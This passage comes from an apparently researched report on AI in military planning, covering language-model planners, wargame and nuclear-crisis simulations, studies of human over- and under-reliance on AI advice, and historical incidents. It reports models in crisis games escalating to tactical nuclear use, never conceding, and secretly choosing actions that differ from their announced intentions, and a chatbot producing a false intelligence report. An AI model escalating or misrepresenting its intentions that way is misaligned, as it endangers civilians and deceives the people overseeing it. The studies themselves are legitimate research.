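
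Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. Hallucinations are less likely when an AI works from a fixed set of checked documents. DASH 3 was a weaker test of the weather problem from DASH 2, because the simulation did not fully model weather. Organizers added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

### The 2026 experiments

In a more complicated experiment in May 2026, the Air Force linked tools that categorized what sensors had found, tools that matched weapons and other capabilities to those findings, and tools that generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and completed five or six with the tools. Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions. Accuracy matters more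 once tools are linked, because their errors compound as they do in a chain of planning assumptions.

*DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes the next experiment, held in July 2026. The rules for using force changed during the scenario, and the experiment put new emphasis on game theory and on problems with no perfect answer, which is closer to the decisions commanders face. But the published accounts of both 2026 experiments focus on speed and software integration, and do not report a percentage of valid options to compare with the 48 and 97 percent from 2025.

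### How COA-GPT makes and revises a plan

COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's experimental planner, is an early example of a language model writing a whole plan. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. A standing instruction assigns the model the role of commander's assistant and includes extracts from military doctrine, such as descriptions of flank attacks and area defense. The user then adds the mission, the terrain, and a list of units with their types and coordinates.

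In the test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective. The terrain description gave the names and coordinates of four bridges. For each plan, the model returned a name, a short description and one command for every unit. Each command was either to move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or to engage a particular enemy unit. Software drew the plan on a map, a person reviewed it and typed comments, and the model rewrote the plan. After approval, a simulator ran the plan several times and recorded the score and the losses on each side.

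Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy ones. They compared it with an expert human and with programs that had learned the game by trial and error. They concluded that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster and adapted better to a commander's intentions.

In the test, enemy ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while enemy aircraft flew a set patrol. Friendly units followed their first command for the whole battle unless someone issued a new plan. The test therefore could not show how COA-GPT would handle an opponent who anticipated its plan.

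To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers also gave every plan the same two rounds of comments. The first told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The second told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to split the other ground units into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. This is a useful test of whether the model can carry out a commander's idea, but the comments contain much of the tactical plan, and the person deserves the credit for that part.

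### Mission analysis by current models

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty much newer language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on mission analysis, which comes earlier in planning and is less mechanical. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were partly incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for judging the models' briefs. Most items described something a good brief should contain, and the rest described specific mistakes.

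The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, briefs included 58 percent of the required points stated outright in a single document, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that a planner had to infer. About 60 percent of the missed points were omissions. In a crisis set in Cuba, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and separately called for publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

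The models did best on the limits that higher headquarters had set, and worst on identifying what the commander still needed to find out before deciding. That weakness matters when a commander and an AI disagree, because the disagreement may result from a question about the enemy that the AI missed. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes on average, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact.

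It is not clear whether human staffs would do better. No officers wrote briefs for comparison, because a good brief takes a planning team a week or more. Another language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with experienced planners about as well as they agreed with each other. The planners agreed only moderately well, since four of them split evenly on 26 of 190 sample judgments. The 3,000-word limit on each brief lowered the scores.

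The 62 percent here and the 97 percent in DASH 3 can both be accurate because they measure different things. The Air Force checked whether the options a system produced would work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also counted what was missing. For example, a plan to take the bridge could be valid in every detail even if nobody had asked whether the enemy had mined it.

### Deciding whether to fight

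In these planning tests, the decision to use force had largely been made already. The DASH 2 software received targets to destroy, and COA-GPT received an order to destroy all hostile forces. A system could plan both attacks well and still give bad advice about whether to attack. That kind of advice is harder to test because there is often no correct answer, so researchers compare the choices models and people make in invented crises.

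*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The teams advised the U.S. president in a fictional confrontation near the Taiwan Strait, where many Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. The teams first recommended when the ships could open fire and how they could use a new AI-enabled weapon. After the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, the teams had to plan a response. The models played the same game separately by simulating a conversation among six advisers.

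GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, which does not show that the rates were equal. The count also gives every action the same weight, from intelligence operations to opening fire.

The models were more cautious than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5 was the most willing of the models to fire on the Chinese boats. It fired more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

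The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. This is a serious fault in a model meant to imitate a human team, but it matters less for a commander who is only asking for advice. The length of the simulated conversation did affect the advice, and models that answered without simulating a discussion tended to be less aggressive.

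### Crisis simulations in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had an explicit deadline.

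| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | Once |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | Never |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of games without one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

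No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have kept the models from conceding, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have contributed, because every match ended with a winner, whereas a real leader could decide that losing territory was better than a nuclear war.

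Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they asked models single questions. Eight models chose from fixed lists of options in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but it also chose no escalation most often, at 58 percent.

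Both studies included GPT-5.2, and the contrast suggests that how often a model uses nuclear weapons depends heavily on the test. A model has more chances to escalate over many turns against a hostile opponent than when it answers one question.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. This is a strict standard, since a model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would meet it on only 44 percent of questions. But that model would give the same answer at least four times on about 84 percent of questions, while the tested models did so on 67 percent. This suggests that the models did not answer some questions consistently. A commander who disagrees with a system's advice could get different advice by asking again.

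Part of the 2024 pattern therefore still holds. Models differ from one another, and their choices change with the wording and setting of a question. Whether current models are more aggressive than human experts is unknown, because neither 2026 study included human players. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his study very high by historical standards, but leaders in real crises faced consequences that players in a game do not.

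### AI planners in staff wargames

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, one about a plan and the other about policy. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran on GPT-4o.

In the first, a team of staff officers asked Donovan for help early in a wargame about the Pacific. Donovan's plan looked sound but required resources the team didn't have. The players took thirty minutes to notice, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly lost them the game. The time a machine saves by writing a plan quickly can be lost if people need half an hour to find the plan's main flaw.

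In the second exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose a U.S. response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first one. That fits the concern about escalation, but the comparison was uneven because the students had a whole exercise to develop their answer.

The instructor leading the exercise then pointed out that the students had overlooked Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned and Donovan had not raised. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models can only extend patterns in existing data and so cannot reason about unprecedented situations. Their evidence, which they describe as anecdotal, does not establish a limit on machines in general. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the students missed Taiwan too, although they were capable of such reasoning. The exercise does show that a staff and a model working from the same incomplete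 documents can miss the same thing, in which case their agreement would be little reassurance.

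## What do military users do when an AI system contradicts them?

In the Army War College exercise, a player defended an unworkable plan because an AI system had produced it. That is an example of automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

How much a person should rely on a system depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose a soldier sorts aircraft into friendly and enemy and is right 77 percent of the time, a system is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 aircraft, they will disagree about 284. The system will be right about 207 of those and the soldier about 77, so the soldier should usually defer to the system. If the system were right only half the time, they would disagree about 500 aircraft, and the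 soldier would be right about 385 of them. The soldier would then be right to ignore the system, even though some of its advice would be correct.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested future officers for both errors. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft in seven or ten seconds each.

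After most answers, the cadet received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The cadet also learned whether this adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still being tested and trained. About half of the recommendations were wrong. When the cadet received no recommendation, the first answer stood.

The civilian comparison group was drawn from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, who gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared the two groups' responses to AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which the picture always showed enough for participants to check the recommendation.

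| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The top and bottom rows describe the same behavior, but the bottom percentages are about twice as high because they exclude the rounds with correct advice. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI, knowledge of AI, and experience with it. The cadets were still less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong advice, and none of the other factors had a statistically significant effect.

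The middle row is harder to interpret. The cadets' 44.4 percent is 229 of 516 rounds, but the advice can have been correct in only about 258 of the 516. If all 229 were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected it nearly nine times out of ten. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

A rough calculation suggests that cadets who were contradicted resisted good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as they were during practice, correct advice contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they kept their wrong answer in about half of these. Wrong advice contradicted them in about 199 rounds, and they gave in 20 times, or 10 percent. Time pressure probably made their first answers less accurate than during practice, which would raise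 both shares.

That does not prove they distrusted the AI. As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, a cadet might keep an answer out of confidence in it, without having any particular view of the AI. Since the advice was no better than a coin toss, a cadet who knew this would have been right to ignore all of it. The cadets did not know, so the experiment shows how often they got the wrong answer but not whether their choices were reasonable.

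The best evidence of the cadets' good judgment is that they responded much more to how well the adviser had been tested than to whether it was an AI or a human. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. The rates were 6.5 percent for an AI adviser and 6.1 percent for a human one. The young civilians hardly reacted to either distinction. The overall switching rate in the paper's summary statistics is about twice as high as these figures, but the cadets switched less than the civilians by either measure.

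West Point's training may explain the difference between the groups, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, were American, and knew more about AI, while the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries. The public also became far more exposed to AI in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is a good reason to expect people to identify aircraft about equally well in 2022 and 2025, but a weaker reason to expect them to be similarly willing to take an AI's advice. Testing American civilian students in 2025 would have made the comparison fairer.

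The civilians were also worse at the task. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against low skill as the main explanation.

The experiment covered only errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a sentry might stop watching the road because the motion detector is silent. A test in which advice always prompts a decision cannot detect this kind of error.

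### Shooting at a person with a camera

West Point cadets received the advice after they had answered, but in an Australian experiment it appeared in the video itself. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play gunners protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through a remote weapon's camera and fired by clicking a mouse.

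In one set of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, and others had boxes and captions that imitated object-recognition software and were sometimes wrong.

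The labels had no detectable effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. What the person was holding mattered much more. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees watching the sharper cabin clips decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle but only 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes if the trainees had used them.

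The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Given the margin of error, correct labels in the same clips could have raised a 50 percent chance of a right decision to about 60 percent, or lowered it to 40. In the blurrier cabin clips, where labels should help most, trainees did somewhat worse without them, a result just short of statistical significance. But this was one of eight estimates for labels, so it could easily be due to chance.

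The researchers had also warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which Dobos and colleagues think may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether. The warning was realistic, since soldiers should know that recognition software makes mistakes, but it gave no error rate. Half the labels in the scenarios were wrong, so a trainee who noticed this had good reason to disregard them. Soldiers who had used a system for months and knew that it mislabeled one object in fifty might treat it differently.

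Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer the evidence of their own eyes, which they have relied on all their lives. The trainees could see the person and the object on the screen, so the labels only repeated or contradicted what they saw. The experiment does not show how they would treat a label on something too distant or well hidden to see.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports that two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that explaining the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

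*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what is probably the same experiment, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

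The West Point cadets, by contrast, treated human and AI advisers much alike. The stakes may explain the difference, because approving a strike that could kill civilians is a graver decision than identifying an aircraft in a survey. The effect of the added detail suggests that participants doubted the system partly because they couldn't see what its recommendation was based on.

Preferring human sources is an error only if the system was at least as reliable as the officers, and making people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the targets are valid. A difference in approval rates doesn't show whether either condition holds. To test that, researchers would need to know the true status of each target, as they did with the aircraft at West Point.

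### What senior officers want from a system

Officers' stated trust follows a similar pattern. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it. Lushenko varied the descriptions' features at random, a method called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much each feature affected trust. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

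Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust, which fell by 0.31 when casualties rose from between zero and two to the highest level in the survey. Accuracy mattered less, with trust averaging 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. Neither where the AI worked (on the ground, in the air or in space) nor which other country had adopted it made a significant difference.

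These officers did not trust AI indiscriminately, but they rated descriptions of a technology and its results, and no system contradicted them. An officer who gives a precise system 0.7 in a survey might still overrule it in a headquarters, or defer to it when tired. The ratings also combine judgments of whether the AI performs reliably and whether its results are acceptable.

### Who answers first

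The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the advice, while the Australian trainees saw both at once. This may matter because the order in which people consider two opinions can change their decision (an order effect).

In the river example, the ford was the better choice if the bridge was more than 40 percent likely to be defended. Suppose a commander's initial estimate of that likelihood is 40 percent. The commander's own evidence points to 10 percent, the system's estimate is 70 percent, and the commander moves halfway toward each in turn. A commander who thinks through their own evidence before looking at the screen goes from 40 to 25 and then to 47.5 percent, and takes the ford. One who looks at the screen first goes from 40 to 55 and then to 32.5 percent, and takes the bridge.

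In this example, the most recent opinion has the most influence. The first opinion can also have the most influence, which is called anchoring. If the commander moves halfway toward the first estimate but only a quarter of the way toward the second, the choices are reversed. Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence makes no difference.

*A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) gives an example from a 1997 Gallup poll. The pollsters asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half the respondents heard the questions in the opposite order, and the results differed by 15 percentage points.

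A commander who has told the staff "the bridge is clear" may also find it harder to accept a system's contrary estimate than one who has only thought it. This could protect against bad advice, but it could also make the commander more likely to reject good advice. The West Point study cannot show how strong this effect is, because every participant answered first.

### Agreeing before delegating

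In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, Humr and Canan (2024) tested whether giving a verdict on an AI's advice changes what people do next. They recruited 192 people, 43 of them students at a graduate school for military officers and the rest from an online job marketplace. Each participant acted as an imagery analyst and saw 21 ambiguous pictures with labels they believed came from several AI systems. The labels were simulated, and 48 percent were correct.

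One group had to agree or disagree with each of the AI's labels, while the other only had to acknowledge them. After a delay of 5 to 35 seconds, participants rated how likely they were to leave this kind of decision to the AI in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. Humr and Canan counted a rating of at least 75 as delegating. Both groups saw the AI's answer before responding, so the experiment doesn't compare people who judge before seeing the answer with people who judge after.

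| Delay | Agreed with the AI | Delegated after agreeing or disagreeing | Delegated after only acknowledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 71% | 46.4% | 41.2% |
| 10 seconds | 85% | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| 15 seconds | 62% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| 20 seconds | 68% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| 25 seconds | 86% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| 30 seconds | 83% | 62.1% | 59.4% |
| 35 seconds | 79% | 55.8% | 52.6% |

People who gave a verdict delegated slightly more often at every delay except 20 seconds. Humr and Canan call this a consistent boost to trust, but the differences are small and they report no significance test. Each group probably gave fewer than 300 ratings at each delay, so chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 4 points, and the largest observed difference is 5.2. Repeated answers from the same people make the comparison even less certain. The differences were larger when Humr and Canan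 counted ratings above 50 or 60 as delegating, although they thought a threshold of 75 better matched earlier research on trust.

Participants accepted about three-quarters of the AI's labels, although fewer than half of all the labels were correct. More than a quarter of all the labels were therefore wrong ones that participants accepted, which is substantial over-reliance. The pictures were hard to interpret, nobody had told the participants how accurate the AI was, and a wrong answer had no consequences.

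### Why use quantum probability?

Humr and Canan focus on the gap between the groups because of a basic rule of probability. Everyone who delegates must either agree or disagree with the AI, whether or not anyone asks. The law of total probability therefore gives

P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

For the group that gave verdicts, the figures at five seconds are

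0.710 × 0.597 + 0.290 × 0.139 = 0.464

If the other group had silently formed the same opinions and acted on them in the same way, it should also have delegated 46.4 percent of the time, but it delegated only 41.2 percent. Humr and Canan treat this gap as a violation of the law of total probability and turn to quantum probability, which allows such gaps.

The theory borrows its mathematics from physics but does not assume that the brain is a quantum system. Its main idea is that a person may have no definite opinion until someone asks, in which case answering creates the opinion. The model gives each possible route to a decision an amplitude, a number that can be negative or complex. Squaring the amplitude's size gives a probability.

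Let x be the amplitude for agreeing and then delegating, and y the amplitude for disagreeing and then delegating. If the person has to give a verdict, only one route remains open, and the total probability of delegating is |x|² + |y|², as in the ordinary rule. Without a verdict, both routes stay open, and the model adds the amplitudes before squaring:

|x + y|² = |x|² + |y|² + 2|x||y| cos θ

The last term, called interference, can raise or lower the total depending on the angle θ, which describes how the two routes combine. At five seconds, |x|² is 0.423 and |y|² is 0.040. Setting cos θ to about −0.2 makes the interference term −0.052 and brings the total down to the observed 0.412.

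The same mathematics can produce order effects, in which the probability of a pair of answers depends on which question comes first. A state of mind is represented as an arrow, and a "yes" to each question as a direction. The probability of a "yes" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction, and answering "yes" turns the arrow to that direction. Suppose the arrow starts at 0 degrees, "the system is reliable" lies at 30 degrees, and "the bridge is defended" lies at 60. Someone who considers the system first says yes to both with probability cos² 30° × cos² 30°, or 0.56. Someone who considers the bridge first says yes to both with probability cos² 60° × cos² 30°, or 0.19. In ordinary probability, the chance that two fixed opinions are both "yes" is the same in either order.

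Unless a theory specifies θ in advance, the interference formula describes the gap but doesn't explain it, because researchers can choose θ after seeing the results. At five seconds, some value of θ would fit any delegation rate between about 20 and 73 percent. At 20 seconds, the gap went the other way, so cos θ has to change sign.

Data can contradict a quantum model. The simplest, two-state version requires the probabilities of delegating after agreeing and after disagreeing to add up to 1, but at five seconds they add up to 0.74. Humr and Canan therefore moved to larger models, and finally to one that mixes quantum behavior with an ordinary Markov model. In a Markov model, a person is always in one definite state and moves between states with set probabilities. Their best-fitting model was mostly quantum, but it fit the shortest delays poorly.

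*A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* found a similarly mixed pattern in an exploratory study. Its quantum model better predicted people's early, fluctuating ratings of an AI's reliability than their later, stable ones.

### Simpler explanations

The gap in Humr and Canan's experiment can be explained without quantum probability. The law of total probability applies only within one set of conditions, and the two groups worked under different ones. If being asked for a verdict changes how people think, the groups can have different probabilities without violating that law.

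This could happen in several ordinary ways. People who have just agreed with a label may delegate to be consistent. People who must give a verdict may also study the picture more closely than people who only click to acknowledge it. A Markov model can represent either change by giving the two groups different transition probabilities. Humr and Canan object that such a model can no longer be tested because it could fit any gap. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a quantum model with a freely chosen angle.

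Order effects also have a classical explanation, the belief-adjustment model, which Humr and Canan mention. In this model, people revise an opinion step by step, and the weight of each piece of information depends on when it arrives. The commander who moved halfway toward each estimate was following a simple version of it. Humr and Canan suggest re-examining the model's results with quantum probability, but their experiment does not compare the two explanations.

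A further experiment could separate some of these explanations by adding a third group that counts the vehicles in each picture before deciding whether to delegate. If this group delegated as often as the group that gave verdicts, closer attention would be the likely cause. If it delegated as often as the group that only acknowledged the label, the verdict itself would matter. The original gap may be due to chance, so it would first have to appear again in a larger sample.

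### When is each error the larger one?

The experiments suggest that people under-rely on AI when they can judge for themselves or when an error could kill civilians. The Australian trainees could see the camera, and the Israeli personnel were most averse to AI when collateral damage was high. Participants over-relied on AI more in Humr and Canan's study, where the evidence was ambiguous and mistakes had no consequences. None of the studies varied all these conditions together, so differences between their participants and tasks may explain part of the pattern.

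The more accurate a system is relative to its user, the more mistakes the user makes by ignoring it. The soldier from the beginning of this section would make 207 errors per 1,000 aircraft by always overruling the 90 percent system and 77 by always deferring to it. But people also check a reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. None of these experiments lasted long enough for users to become complacent, so they probably understate over-reliance in operations, where it has contributed to deaths. A staff may reduce over-reliance by requiring people to record their own answers before seeing the system's, but this could also lead people to defend those answers.

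The consequences of an error depend on what the AI advised, so the number of errors is not the only thing that matters. Following a wrong "rifle" label (over-reliance) and ignoring a correct "camera" label (under-reliance) both end with an innocent person shot.

Suppose shooting down a friendly aircraft is five times as bad as letting an enemy one escape. The soldier should then fire only if the aircraft is at least 83 percent likely to be an enemy. If the system classifies the aircraft as an enemy and the soldier thinks it is friendly, the chance of an enemy is about 73 percent, assuming that both types are equally common. The soldier should hold fire even though the system is probably right. If the system classifies it as friendly and the soldier thinks it is an enemy, the chance is only 27 percent, and the soldier should follow the system and hold fire. Holding fire is the right decision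 in both cases, but it would look inconsistent in a tally of how often the soldier followed the system.

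## What do real incidents show about human and machine judgment?

In those experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, and no one died because of a participant's mistake. Investigators and journalists have described five real incidents in enough detail to compare what a machine indicated with what people believed. Three, between 1983 and 2003, involved automated systems that used rules written by engineers, rather than machine learning, to track and classify objects. The other two, both in 2026, involved a chatbot and the Maven Smart System, the U.S. military's AI-enabled targeting platform.

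### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show that the plane climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code.

The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was attacking them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, traced part of this belief to a sailor who reported a code associated with F-14s. The sailor had probably left his equipment set to the airport's distance after the airliner had flown on, so it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Other sailors called out that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although its recorded altitude was rising. One officer warned that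 it might be a commercial flight.

The ship sent radio warnings and received no answer. Captain Will Rogers had known of the possible threat for less than four minutes when he decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

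Fogarty's team thought the crew had expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the data to that expectation, which the investigation called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. That is a strong point in the machine's favor, but the large screens in the control room did not show altitude. Sailors had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare readings over time during a gun battle.

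The crew could have caught the error by taking two altitude readings a few seconds apart and reading the numbers aloud. They could also have caught it by asking the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain had judged the same aircraft harmless but did not challenge the cruiser before it fired. In response to this incident, the Navy began the research that produced Morrison and colleagues' display, which lists the evidence for and against each assessment.

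### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defense system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it misclassified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot misidentified a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

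The crew in Kuwait believed that a missile was heading for their radar. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The pilot of the F/A-18 died in the second incident, ten days later. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting no one.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's rules for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were designed to cover the many types in use worldwide instead of those that Iraq might have. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed. The Patriot crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on how to spot a false alarm.

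The board thought that if the battery had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A better view of the surrounding air traffic would also have helped, but some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticized how much Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software. It reported about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false warnings alongside nine real ones. Nearly a third of its warnings would then have been false, even though it was right about 99.99 percent of the flights. If the enemy never fired a particular type of missile, every warning of that type would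 be false.

But the crews could not have ignored the system. The nine ballistic missiles were real, and a crew that waited for certainty each time might have let one through. A warning about an anti-radiation missile deserved more doubt than one about a ballistic missile, but the crews' training had not prepared them to treat the two differently.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet command center for early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The Soviet Union published no inquiry, so the details come mainly from later interviews with Petrov and other officers.

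Petrov believed the warning was false because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes him as choosing not to alert his superiors. By Petrov's own account, he did call them, but to report a malfunction.

There were no missiles. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Ground radar provided an independent check. It would have detected real missiles some minutes later, when they rose above the horizon, but it detected none.

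Bayes' rule helps explain why Petrov's disbelief was reasonable. Suppose he had put the chance of an American attack on any given night at one in 100,000, and the new system raised a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the satellites were certain to detect a real attack, the alarm would have raised the probability of an attack to only about 1 percent. The small number of missiles reported should have lowered it further.

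Still, five missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership could have been the start of a larger attack, and Soviet leaders feared such a strike. Petrov later described his decision as at best a 50-50 guess. People remember it as wise partly because he turned out to be right. An officer who reasoned the same way during a real attack would have delayed the warning.

### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a U.S. intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the episode that September.

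*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a Special Operations Command analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

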